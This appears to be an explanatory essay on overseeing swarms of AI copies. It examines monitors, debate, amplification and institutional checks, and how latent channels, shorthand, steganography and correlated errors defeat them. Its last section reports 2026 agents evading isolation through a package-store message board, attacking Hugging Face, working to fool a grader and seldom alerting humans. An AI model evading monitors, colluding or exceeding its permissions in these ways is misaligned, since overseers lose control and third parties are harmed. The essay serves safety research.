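# Does oversight of many AI instances depend on slow, readable communication between them?

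## What does it mean to oversee many copies of one model?

Overseeing an AI system means seeing what it is doing, judging whether that is acceptable, and being able to correct or stop it. With one chatbot and one user, the simplest way to do this is to read the conversation. AI companies now also run hundreds or thousands of copies of a single model at once, which split a job among themselves and message one another as they work. Most of what a person can see of such a group is text: the copies' messages, shared files and written reasoning. Many plans for overseeing these groups assume that the text arrives slowly enough to inspect and that a reader can understand it.

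The Cooperative AI Foundation argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that many safety properties of individual AI systems don't carry over to a group, and that a group may be hard to monitor even if each member is easy to monitor alone. Its example is the GTG-1002 hacking campaign. The attackers split harmful work into pieces across a system of AI agents, and Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch it.

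### What the copies share

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which developers set by training and normally leave fixed while the model is in use. An instance, or copy, is one running session of the model. It works on a body of text called its context, which holds its instructions, any documents or search results it has received, and everything it has written so far. Copies of one model have identical weights, but each has its own context. One copy has no access to what another has read or written unless something passes that information between them. A swarm is many instances running at the same time on the same or related tasks.

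Shared weights make copies behave alike in similar situations. In *More than Independent*, Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026) use the term "default salience" for whatever stands out to a copy from its prompt and weights alone. Copies of one model have the same default salience, so they can settle on the same option without communicating.

### How copies exchange information

In a common arrangement, one instance, the orchestrator, splits up a job, starts other instances, called subagents, and sends each of them instructions. The subagents return their results as text. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, says that subagents should treat the orchestrator as a customer or user. The orchestrator should treat whatever they return as information to weigh, and is not bound by any instructions it contains.

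Copies can also write to each other directly. *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature for this in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One session leads and the others are teammates, each with its own context. They share a task list, and file locking stops two copies from claiming the same task at once. Each copy has a mailbox, an ordinary file on the user's computer. The user can open any teammate's transcript, and can message or interrupt that teammate.

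That is about as easy to inspect as communication between copies gets, yet nobody reads some of it. When a teammate submits a plan for the lead's approval, the software approves it in the lead's session as soon as it arrives, without the lead reviewing it. The teammate's later edits and commands still go through permission prompts. When the session ends, Claude Code deletes the team's directory, which contains the mailboxes, but session transcripts stay on disk for a period the user controls.

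One person at a terminal can follow a team of four or five agents. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down and produce unbounded speeds. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the group of agents that found the proof had roughly 10,000 running at once. Agents could message others in their own group, and staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to gather the most useful findings from each group and pass them on. The agents reached the answer about 88 hours after the first launch. They sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

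Those figures work out to eight or nine messages a second, and one message for every 48,000 tokens written. A person who spent ten seconds on each message would need more than ten months without sleep to read them all. Reading the whole output at 250 words a minute would take over 700 years. OpenAI states that it kept the monitoring and isolation it applies to all its frontier evaluations. Software has to do nearly all of any reading at this volume, and in practice that software is often other models.

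### What happens inside a copy

A model writes text one token at a time. A token may be a short word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. The model chooses each token from a fixed list, adds it to the context, and runs again to produce the next. If the list has 100,000 entries, one token can carry at most about 17 bits of information, since 2^17 is about 131,000. Text therefore carries little information compared with what goes on inside the model.

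Chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out in tokens before it acts or answers. The model can use it as scratch paper because what it writes becomes part of the context for its next step. An overseer who reads it may see a plan before the model carries it out. Other copies normally do not see it. The messages that an instance sends them are separate from its chain of thought, so an overseer may be able to read one without the other.

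To produce each token, the model passes data through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer computes a list of numbers, typically thousands long, called a hidden state. A hidden state can hold information about the meaning of the text, alternatives to the next word, and much else that never appears in the output. The last layer's hidden state determines the probability of each possible next token. The software picks one and adds only that token to the text.

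At each layer, a model computes two further lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, and stores them in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. When it processes a later token, it compares that token with the stored keys to find which earlier tokens matter, then draws on their values. The cache is in effect a working record of everything that copy of the model has read, in numbers that people cannot read directly.

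The layout of these parts explains why written reasoning is worth reading. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, information moves up through the layers and sideways to later tokens, but never back down. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that a result from an upper layer can therefore reach the lower layers at a later position only through a visible token. A model with 80 layers gets 80 steps of computation in a row and must then write something down before it can build further on the result. Long enough chains of reasoning have to pass through text, though short ones need not.

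Separate copies of a model don't have to communicate in text. Because they have the same weights, one copy can use another's hidden states and cache entries, and a developer could pass these between them directly. This is called latent communication. *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), by the AI safety group Redwood Research, recommends that AI companies disclose three forms of it: agents that communicate in internal states, shared memories stored in that form, and agents that receive parts of one another's KV cache. Redwood warns that latent communication could quickly make agents much harder to monitor.

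### Four properties that "slow and readable" runs together

People usually describe communication between copies as slow and legible, which conflates four properties: bandwidth, legibility, whether the channel is observed, and independence. Any one of them can fail while the other three hold.

Suppose a company uses four copies of one model to build a payment system. Copies A and B write the code, and copies C and D review it. No change goes live until both reviewers approve. The reviewers look only for faults in the code. A human engineer reads the four copies' messages to each other to check whether A and B have run the required security tests.

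Bandwidth is how much information a channel can carry per message or per second. If it rises and nothing else changes, the copies still write plain English in a recorded channel, and the reviewers still do their job well. But the four copies now exchange 30,000 messages a day, and the engineer reads 500 of them. In one of the unread messages, A tells B that it has skipped the slowest security test to save time. The message is clear and logged, but the engineer doesn't find it until a month after release. Oversight failed because the copies sent more messages than the engineer could read, so a faster reader, such as a trusted monitoring model, would fix the problem.

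A message is legible if a human, or a model that the human has good reason to trust, can tell what it means. Suppose the copies now send twenty messages a day and the engineer reads every one, but over weeks of work their notes have shrunk to a shorthand in which "ledger as on Tuesday" means that A has skipped the test. The engineer sees only a harmless remark about a ledger, and more reading time would not help. Schulz (2025) writes about the chain of thought of single models, but his distinctions also apply to messages between copies. He separates reasoning that no longer takes place in text from text that no longer shows its meaning. He divides the latter into three kinds: linguistic drift, which is the case here; steganography, where a message is hidden inside ordinary-looking content; and alien reasoning, which follows steps that people do not recognise.

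A channel is observed if the overseer knows of it, records it and reads it. Suppose the official messages are few, plain and complete on what they cover, but A leaves B a note about the skipped test in a folder of temporary files. Nobody logs that folder, so the channel is unobserved, even though the note is one English sentence that anyone who opened the folder would understand. Something like this happened on a large scale in July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to isolate sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned message board, by Redwood Research's count.

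Independence concerns the copies themselves, and it can fail even when they send each other nothing. This time the writers run every test and say so plainly, but A's code rounds refunds wrongly in a rare case that no test covers. C and D both miss the fault because they have the same weights and read the same code under the same instructions. This is a common-mode error, a mistake that several checkers make from a shared cause.

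Suppose each of the two reviewers misses 10 percent of faults. If their misses are unrelated, the chance that both miss a given fault is 1 percent. If they always miss the same faults, the chance is 10 percent and the second review adds nothing. In general, with a miss rate *p* and a correlation *r* between the two reviewers' misses, the chance that both miss is *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*). A correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5 percent, more than five times the rate the company would expect if it assumed independence.

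How similarly copies behave depends on their contexts as well as their weights. Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution* that Claude should be cautious about acting on its own judgement partly because it runs at such scale that one error can recur across many conversations. But different assignments can lead copies to look in different places. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, compared a coordinating swarm with agents that searched separately for software vulnerabilities. The two methods found only 12 of the same vulnerabilities. The swarm steered itself towards promising areas, while the separate agents had fixed areas to search. This is good evidence that varied contexts spread a search out, but not that two copies looking at the same lines of code would notice different faults, which is what the payment company needs from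 C and D.

The properties also affect one another. Reading the writer's justification can make a reviewer's judgment of the code less independent, even if the channel between them is slow, plain, and fully recorded. Removing the channel restores only part of that independence, because the writer and reviewer still share the same weights.

### Which checks need which property

A check is any procedure that can catch or stop bad work by the copies. A company normally has several checks, and they depend on different things. It is therefore more useful to ask which of the four properties each check needs, and what happens to each check when one of those properties is lost, than to ask whether oversight as a whole depends on slow, readable communication.

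At the payment company, the engineer's reading depends on three of these conditions. The traffic has to stay within reading capacity, the messages have to mean what they seem to mean, and the copies must have no other way to communicate. The rule that both reviewers must approve depends above all on independence. It could fail even if every message were clear, and it could work without C and D writing to anyone.

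Other checks depend very little on communication between the copies. Claude Code lets a user attach a script that runs whenever a teammate marks a task as complete and can reject the completion. If the payment company's script ran the security test itself, A's decision to skip the test would make no difference, regardless of what A told B or in what form. The script would still miss the rounding error, which no test covers, and it would protect the company only as long as the copies could not alter it.

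## Which oversight proposals assume slow, readable messages?

Few of the larger versions of the payment company's checks that researchers have proposed need communication to be both slow and readable. Proposals to read what models write need the text to mean what it appears to mean, but software does the reading, so volume is a smaller problem. Paul Christiano's plan for many cooperating copies does limit how much each copy reads at once, to protect it from messages that could corrupt it. Debate between models, Eric Drexler's mixed groups of AI systems, and AI institutions with separate roles depend mainly on the systems not siding with one another against their users.

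### Reading what models write

Most research on this kind of oversight concerns the chain of thought of a single model. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend that AI companies invest in monitors. These are automated systems that read a model's chain of thought and other relevant information, and flag suspicious behaviour. The company can then block an action, replace it with a safer one, or examine it more closely.

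The monitor has to be able to get useful information from the text. Korbak and colleagues describe the condition for this as the "externalized reasoning property": on hard enough tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default people can understand what it writes there. The first part follows from the transformer's architecture. The second is only an observation about current models, which learn from human text early in training and mostly go on using words as people do. A model could in principle give its tokens private meanings.

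Korbak and colleagues also distinguish between reasoning a model has to write down and reasoning it only tends to write down. A model might need written steps to plan the theft of its own weights. Skipping a slow security test takes almost no reasoning, so copy A would mention it in its chain of thought only out of habit, and further training could remove that habit. They think many of the most severe risks require extended reasoning, but they leave open whether most serious harms do.

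Developers could lose readable reasoning in several ways. Training that rewards only correct final answers may cause the language to drift from ordinary English. Rewarding reasoning for looking good may make the text a worse record of how the model reached its decision. New architectures may also let a model reason at length in hidden states without writing anything.

A swarm complicates the argument because its copies can divide a long computation among themselves. Suppose a task takes 1,000 sequential steps of computation, and a copy can do 80 of them before it has to write something down. Thirteen copies could each do a share silently and hand the result to the next. If they can only pass text, the intermediate results appear in twelve messages, and no copy needs to write a chain of thought. An overseer would have to read those messages, not just chains of thought, to have a chance of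 seeing the computation. If the copies pass hidden states instead, they could do the whole computation without producing any readable text.

Redwood Research suggests that companies could measure opaque serial depth for a whole group of communicating models. This is the longest chain of computation that can run without passing through readable text. Redwood warns that the measure would be incomplete, because agents could share parts of their KV caches while adding little to the depth. It therefore wants companies to test directly whether their models can communicate in ways that are hard to monitor.

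The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* likewise treats communication between agents as something to oversee, alongside internal activations, chains of thought and external actions. The institute interviewed 25 experts and reviewed the literature. It concludes that existing methods largely work on today's systems but depend on features, such as text-based reasoning, that may not last. It identifies more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. Some of the loss could go unnoticed because no one routinely tracks many of the features that matter.

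Later work on single models has made "readable" more precise. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores legibility separately from coverage (roughly, how much of the relevant reasoning the text includes). *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways monitoring can fail. At the payment company, A's reasoning might never mention the skipped test, might mention it in a shorthand that nobody understands, or might mention it plainly to a monitor that draws the wrong conclusion. The paper treats missing information as the most pressing failure, because no monitor can learn anything from text that adds nothing to the prompt.

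The same paper reports that training can improve monitorability, even in models where it has already degraded. Developers may therefore be able to restore readable reasoning, not just try to preserve it. It is less clear how well the gains hold up under further training or when a model tries to evade the monitor.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. According to *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), developers who rested their whole safety case on chain-of-thought monitoring would have to keep chains of thought monitorable or train another model to translate them. They would also have to show that a model cannot cause a catastrophe without writing anything down. For a swarm, they would have to show that the whole group cannot do so either.

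### Keeping messages too small to carry an attack

Christiano proposed iterated amplification for questions too hard for one person to judge. A person breaks the question into pieces and gives them to many copies of an AI assistant, which can break them down further. Developers train a new assistant to imitate the group's answers, then repeat this with copies of the new assistant.

The copies could fail in two ways that need different remedies. Paul Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* describes a hypothetical copy that turns against its group by chance on one day in a million. Having many copies work together might reduce the group's failures to one day in a billion, because two members would rarely fail at once. But a clever argument for sabotage, which Christiano calls an attack, might corrupt any copy that read it, so ten copies that read it would fail together. This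 is the same common-mode error as the payment reviewers', and adding copies does not prevent it.

Christiano's answer is to limit what each copy reads. The group splits a large question into smaller ones until every piece is too simple to contain an attack. For this to work, Christiano needs a measure of simplicity. Imagine a well-meaning person who picks questions at random by a variety of methods, and let *µ*(*Q*) be the chance of picking question *Q*. The complexity of the question is then

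*k*(*Q*) = −log *µ*(*Q*),

so a common question is simple and a long, carefully constructed one is complex.

Half the time, the person picks a question by thinking of another one and choosing one of its *N* sub-questions. If many questions *Q*ᵢ lead to the same sub-question *Q*′, *µ*(*Q*′) is greater than 1/(2*N*) of the sum of the *µ*(*Q*ᵢ). The sub-question is therefore simpler than the question it came from, provided no single *Q*ᵢ makes up more than 1/(2*N*) of that sum. With 16 sub-questions the limit is 1/32, so each split has to discard about five bits of information about the original question. "When did this happen?" easily meets this condition, because it could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the effects of the Spanish flu.

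The plan then depends on the simplest possible attack being more complex than the simplest pieces the group needs. Christiano thinks people could test this. Someone who wrote a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, would produce about 200,000 a year, and ten people would produce 2 million. A deliberate search might find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, so a test equivalent to 100 million random questions is feasible. Christiano feels fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ questions contain no attack and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰, and he is unsure where between them attacks would begin.

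The two figures correspond to very small messages, about 27 and 100 bits. Two words chosen freely from a list of 10,000 give 10⁸ combinations, and eight words give more than 10³⁰. An ordinary question can be longer because much of its wording is predictable, but a page of original argument would far exceed the limit.

Here low bandwidth is an explicit safety feature. The limit applies to each message, not to how many messages the group sends per second. A person does not have to read the traffic, because the limit protects the copies themselves. But it must hold on every route between them. One unobserved folder of full-length notes or one hidden state containing thousands of numbers would defeat it.

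Christiano accepts that the limit makes the group worse at skills that can't be broken into pieces. For example, if no copy may see a whole French sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough rounds the group may know no French and be able only to recommend a dictionary. Copies in today's swarms read long documents and exchange whole files, so they don't have the protection this limit provides.

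Keeping messages small does not guarantee that the group will behave well. One copy might ask what the user values, and another might ask which action best serves those values. Each question looks innocent, but together they can produce a system that pursues a rough and possibly mistaken idea of what the user wants. Christiano regards this problem as unsolved.

### Setting one copy against another

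In debate, copies of a model argue against each other. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* that two agents take turns making short statements about a question, up to a limit, after which a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The agents learn by self-play, in which a model trains against itself, and one side's gain is the other's loss. Each agent therefore has a reason to expose the other's errors to a judge who could not have found them alone.

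The proposal draws on complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge with limited time who checks an answer directly can settle problems in the class NP, which have short proofs. With best play on both sides of a debate, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class thought to be much larger. Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only a few pixels of each image. When competing agents chose the pixels, its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 percent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 percent with four.

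Debate needs arguments that are clear enough for the judge to follow and short enough for the judge's limited time. Some versions relax the limit on length by letting the debaters narrow their disagreement to one small point, so the judge has to decide only that point. Every version still requires that the debaters do not cooperate against the judge. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) lists collusion between debaters as a clear way for debate to fail.

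The rewards are supposed to prevent this. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) defines them formally. If *p* is the probability that the judge accepts the first debater's claim, that debater's expected payoff is *p* and the opponent's is 1 − *p*. The payoffs always add up to 1, so the debaters cannot both gain. If the claim is true, the first debater has a strategy that needs only limited computing time and succeeds with at least a fixed probability whatever the opponent does.

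That guarantee protects the judge against one dishonest debater, but it does not cover a debate in which both sides withhold information. When one model plays both sides, its average payoff is 1/2 however well it argues, so two copies that both suppress an awkward fact lose nothing on average. Training would end this only if one copy tried using the fact and won. Because the copies share weights, they might both suppress the fact without communicating privately.

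In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) call this problem exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training will not reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use good counterarguments that it would rather humans did not know about. Their safety case requires evidence that this is not happening, which they say they do not yet know how to obtain robustly. One idea is to freeze one debater and train the other further against it. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, that suggests the pair had not been leaving strong arguments unused.

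Their version also changes the debate by having one model break its argument into smaller claims and another assign each claim a probability. This is meant to stop a debater from winning with an argument whose flaw neither side can find in a reasonable time.

Speed matters most in Buhl and colleagues' plan when the trained model is deployed. They imagine copies doing AI research in a data centre with no outside connection. The copies work for perhaps 12 hours and send back a report, and then the company resets the data centre, which limits how many coordinated actions the copies can take. The company keeps training the model throughout, and the plan can work despite some errors as long as *ρk* stays small, where *ρ* is the most harm one decision can do and *k* is the delay before retraining. A thousand copies make about a thousand times as many decisions in the same period as one copy, so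 the company would have to retrain them sooner or leave less at stake in each decision.

Evidence that debate helps is mixed. Buhl and colleagues report that it had improved judges' accuracy when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, but had not done so when the gap in information was small or absent. More recently, *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) proved that opposed debaters can be worse for learning than debaters who cooperate to help the learner reach the right answer, and that a slightly unreliable judge can do disproportionate damage. But a developer who switched to cooperating debaters to train a model faster would give up the opposed rewards that make debate useful as a check.

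### Relying on many different systems

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) suggests that advanced AI could be a large set of systems that each perform a service, rather than a single agent with its own goals. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which adapts a chapter of that report, describes how these systems could work together. Some models compete to propose plans, others compete to find problems with them, and people use that advice to choose a plan. Specialised agents carry out the plan while separate systems monitor them and report to humans. No single system has to be trustworthy, provided that the systems do not collude.

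According to Drexler, collusion is easier when there are few participants, when the scheme can survive some of them refusing to join, and when they have similar histories and goals. Free communication, repeated decisions that everyone can observe, and common knowledge of the whole situation also make it easier. Designers can reverse these conditions by using many different systems with opposed roles, connecting them by only a few planned channels, and giving them separate tasks with no memory of earlier ones. Drexler argues that good engineering favours most of these choices anyway, since varied critics catch more mistakes and fewer connections mean fewer unwanted dependencies.

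Drexler states his assumptions about communication and independence explicitly. Nobody has to read every message, but the designers have to control which systems can send information to which others. By Drexler's list, a swarm of 10,000 copies is a poor candidate. Its size makes collusion harder, but the copies share weights, can message one another freely, and make long series of decisions on shared work. They can also infer that the others are copies and will probably reason as they do.

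Drexler restated the case in 2022, and critics replied that very capable systems would notice that they all gain by cooperating and would find a way to do it. They might not even need to communicate, because each could predict how the others would reason and cooperate if it expected them to cooperate too. Limits on messages would then achieve little. Drexler answered that rejecting such a promising approach would require something close to a theorem, and that the objection assumes every highly capable system is a mind with plans of its own. A system can be extremely good at a bounded design or planning task without being such a mind.

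The disagreement is therefore partly about what people will build. Drexler's argument is strongest for systems that answer one question and keep no memory of it, and weaker for agents that work together for days towards a shared goal, which is how companies now run their swarms.

Another argument was that systems with the goal of exposing the others would seem to have little reason to cooperate with them. Critics replied that only exactly opposite goals rule out a deal that benefits both sides, and that current training cannot set goals nearly that precisely. Drexler's plan, however, needs collusion to be fragile enough that one honest critic can spoil it, which does not require exactly opposite goals.

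The objection most relevant to swarms is that Drexler expected a wide variety of services, but a few companies have instead built a few large models and run enormous numbers of copies of each. A company can mix models from different developers, and experiments have found that mixed models coordinate less well than copies do, but the company has to add that variety itself. Some readers take the middle view that large, carefully designed groups could avoid collusion, but two unrestricted debaters would become increasingly likely to collude as they grew more capable. If they are right, Drexler's argument offers little support for debate.

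### Separating roles and keeping records

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider the possibility that human-level general intelligence first appears in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. As an institutional safeguard, they propose running such agents inside a controlled market. Each agent would have a cryptographic identity linked to its legal owner and a registered role that limits what it may do. The market would record transactions and decisions in a ledger that nobody can alter unnoticed. Requests between certain parts of the market would go through slow, monitored gateways, and automatic circuit breakers would halt activity that looks dangerous.

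Tomašev and colleagues write that agents can communicate at very high bandwidth and may be copies of one model, so they do not assume slow communication. They expect interactions to outpace human overseers and call for automated monitoring. They also recognize that agents can collude without messages, since pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high by watching the market. Their remedies include deposits that agents forfeit if an independent AI overseer finds wrongdoing, and software that searches transactions for suspicious patterns.

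They do rely on observation, and suggest that a group of agents may be easier to govern than one large system because overseers can regulate "a transparent, external system of interactions" rather than a hidden thought process. That holds only for interactions that pass through the market. The ledger can show that two agents exchanged a file and that it hasn't changed since, but if the file contains hidden states, the record does not reveal what they mean. Some of the other measures depend less on readable messages. For example, a circuit breaker can respond to a sudden rise in the number of transactions even if nobody understands them.

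Independence matters just as much. Tomašev and colleagues say their layers of defence would be robust if the layers' failures were largely uncorrelated. The market might use AI systems as judges of completed work, monitors and overseers. If all were copies of the model that did the work, they could, like the payment company's two reviewers, miss the same problems. An agent's identity record would show who is legally responsible for it, but would reveal that these systems shared a model only if it also named the underlying model.

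Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, put more weight on roles. They compare AI institutions to a courtroom, which works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined positions regardless of who fills them. Governments and companies would use AI systems to check one another. For example, a labour department's system might audit a company's hiring algorithm, and a court's system might review risk assessments made by an executive-branch system.

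The comparison with human courts leaves out that a human judge and attorney are different people, while copies of one model could fill both positions. Evans and colleagues partly address this by calling for government systems with distinct values built in, but they do not discuss shared weights or private channels between the auditor and the system it audits. Two copies with different instructions might pursue different aims and still overlook the same flaw.

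There is some evidence that one set of weights can produce useful disagreement. Evans and colleagues describe their earlier finding that reasoning models argue with themselves in their chains of thought, moving between perspectives that question and correct one another, and that this accounts for part of their advantage on hard problems. The finding does not show that a second copy of the model would catch the errors that remain after the first has finished arguing with itself.

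Institutions also need to test the group as a whole. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which proposes a separation of powers for economies of AI agents, points out that verifying that each agent is safe does not ensure that the system they form is safe.

A rule against collusion is also hard to write because people disagree about what the word covers. The forum post *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* argues that developers train agents to coordinate on large jobs, and that the same ability will appear where nobody wants it. A commenter replied that collusion means a secret agreement, so a rule could forbid secrecy and still allow ordinary teamwork. But the OpenAI agents that used an unsanctioned message board in July 2026 seldom seemed concerned with hiding from people, so a rule against secrecy would have missed much of what went wrong. Forbidding harmful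 cooperation instead would require someone to judge which cooperation is harmful.

Like these institutions, schemes in which one model watches another require a watcher that can see what matters and does not side with the model it watches. The table shows where each family of proposals depends on communication.

| Family | Step where communication matters | Property needed | Stated or tacit |
|---|---|---|---|
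| Reading chains of thought and messages | A monitor reads the text to work out what a model is doing | Legibility and an observed channel; high bandwidth is acceptable if the monitor can keep up | Stated for one model by Korbak and colleagues; extended to messages between agents by Redwood Research |
| Iterated amplification | Each copy reads a small piece of a question | Low bandwidth per message, on every channel | Low bandwidth stated; control of every channel follows from it |
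| Debate | Two copies argue in front of a judge | Legibility, and debaters that do not cooperate | Stated through opposed rewards; Buhl and colleagues add the need to rule out held-back arguments |
| Many different AI systems | Systems propose plans and criticise one another's work | Independence and controlled channels | Stated by Drexler |
| Markets, ledgers and identity records | Software records and limits what agents exchange | Observed channels, and defences that fail independently | Stated by Tomašev and colleagues, who expect high bandwidth |
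| Separate roles and mutual audit | One AI system audits another | Independence of the auditor | Distinct values stated by Evans and colleagues; separate weights and the absence of private channels tacit |

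## What happened when copies coordinated in plain text?

In two incidents in 2026, AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found places to leave each other written messages. Both channels were slow, and most of the messages used English words. People at OpenAI could have read them, but hardly anyone did for weeks. The few who noticed the early messages did not stop what followed.

### The message board

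In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account, and a longer technical report accompanies it. OpenAI also gave six days of access at its offices to Redwood Research's chief scientist and two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how the agents organised themselves and why they joined the attack.

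The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a secret string called the flag. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be exploited this way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task and no permitted way to contact the others. But the agents all installed software from the same package store, Artifactory, where they could see traces of one another. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were instances of one unreleased research model. Nearly all the rest were instances of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

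By then OpenAI's agents had been leaving notes for two months. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in a training run on May 12 needed a protein database file it could not reach, so it left a note in Artifactory asking others to upload it. Other agents found notes like this one the next day, and over time they added their own. The access OpenAI had given them for installing packages was enough to do this, so they needed no security flaw.

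In early July, the agents' traffic brought down the package store. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) says that OpenAI discovered the messages and shut them down. OpenAI later said that the loss of the messages was a side effect of the rebuild, and that the leaders handling the incident did not yet know the message board existed. OpenAI's account is less flattering to the company and probably more accurate.

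OpenAI restarted its tests on July 7. By 17:00 UTC the next day, about 20 hours after the first agents in the investigators' data began work, agents were again leaving messages on a board. At about 23:00, another agent, unaware of that board, set up a second one, which became the main board for the attack.

The new agents could not have got the idea from the old messages, which no longer existed. But the research model had been in training while the first board was active, and OpenAI found that unauthorised communication rose during a training run that contributed to the model. OpenAI believes the habit spread from other training, in which it lets agents work together. If so, the habit was in the model's weights, and closing a channel would delete the messages but leave new copies with the same tendency to create another channel.

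### How roles and rules arose

An agent with an impossible task posted the first message on the main board, asking for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

The agents gave themselves names, often taken from their tasks. The board's founder called itself PHASEONE10841, after the program it had to break into and the number of its task. Nearly every message began with "zz", usually followed by a word for its type, such as ASK or ANSWER. Many also included the sender, the recipient, the time and a label to use in reply. Nobody had designed this format, and new arrivals copied it from the existing messages.

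Delegation began about ten hours after the board was started. An agent with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget arrived and asked for the founder's notes. The founder sent them and handed over its work. Wijk and colleagues call this successor PHASEONE[big], because OpenAI redacted part of its name. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and many of the agents that accepted them passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big].

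PHASEONE[big] also appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and press them to run experiments that could ruin those agents' own tasks but would give the group information. After reading the ExploitGym paper, the agents expected a grader to check how they had obtained their flags, and much of this work was meant to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the effort could not have raised anyone's score.

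To avoid spoiling one another's work, agents that shared files and tools settled on a few command words, including HOLD, STOP and VETO, and a rule that each shared item has one owner. In one case, a shared file disappeared while its owner was silent. A teammate had a spare copy, but only the owner was allowed to write the file. The teammate looked up what another agent had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, received no veto and replaced the file. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. Other agents followed the procedure but missed its purpose. One proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came.

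On July 9, one agent created a personal mailbox that nobody used. About five hours later, another agent, apparently unaware of the first mailbox, had the same idea because the main list had grown too long to read easily, and other agents copied it. Copies of one model may well choose the same solution when they meet the same problem, but a mailbox is obvious enough that two unrelated programmers might both think of it.

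By July 13, agents were posting under each other's names, at least once by accident. Some began to sign their messages cryptographically so that others could check that the same agent had written them. At least 19 agents published the keys for this, and they sent 429 signed messages that day. One agent still acted on a signed message without checking the signature. An overseer reading the board would also have had difficulty telling who wrote each message, since a name on a plain English message does not prove who wrote it.

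The board also made the agents less independent of one another. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on it during the main phase of the attack soon joined in. OpenAI describes one agent that had decided against running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued.

Some agents refused to take part. When one asked whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea. But when Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human, they found between three and six, and none of them alerted anyone. A safeguard that relied on copies to report one another would have failed here. Shared weights cannot fully explain this, because instances of GPT-5.6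 Sol also joined the attack.

### A slow channel that nobody was watching

The main board carried about 63,000 ordinary messages in roughly 121 hours, or one every seven seconds from the whole group. Each agent averaged about 50 messages over the five days. The agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem sent messages nearly 60 times as fast. Entries on the board also had to be short, so agents split files into pieces and posted them one by one. The average file took almost 190 entries.

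Despite all this, the agents built an organisation with managers, recruiters and rules. Christiano's limit on message size allows only a few freely chosen words, so it would probably have ruled out most of what they sent. But a channel that is far too slow to transmit hidden states can still be fast enough to run a project with hundreds of members.

OpenAI had several chances to discover the board. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using it. On June 27, a security tool flagged unusual network activity, and the staff who responded traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the package store as a message board. They advised that the run could continue. OpenAI investigated a third time after the July 4 outage, focusing on the damage to the store. On July 19, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, an alert about unusual use of login credentials finally exposed the July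 activity.

The three alerts from June 27 onwards came from network traffic, an overloaded server and odd account activity. The alerts would have worked equally well if the agents had written in code. The June 27 episode also shows that knowing of a channel and looking at it isn't enough. The responders understood that agents were exchanging messages, but according to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize the significance of this.

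OpenAI already had automated monitors that read chains of thought, but it did not run them on these tests. It says that its current monitoring system would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This claim may be somewhat generous, because OpenAI has since improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident. But the agents wrote about their plans so openly that a monitor would not have needed to be especially good to catch them.

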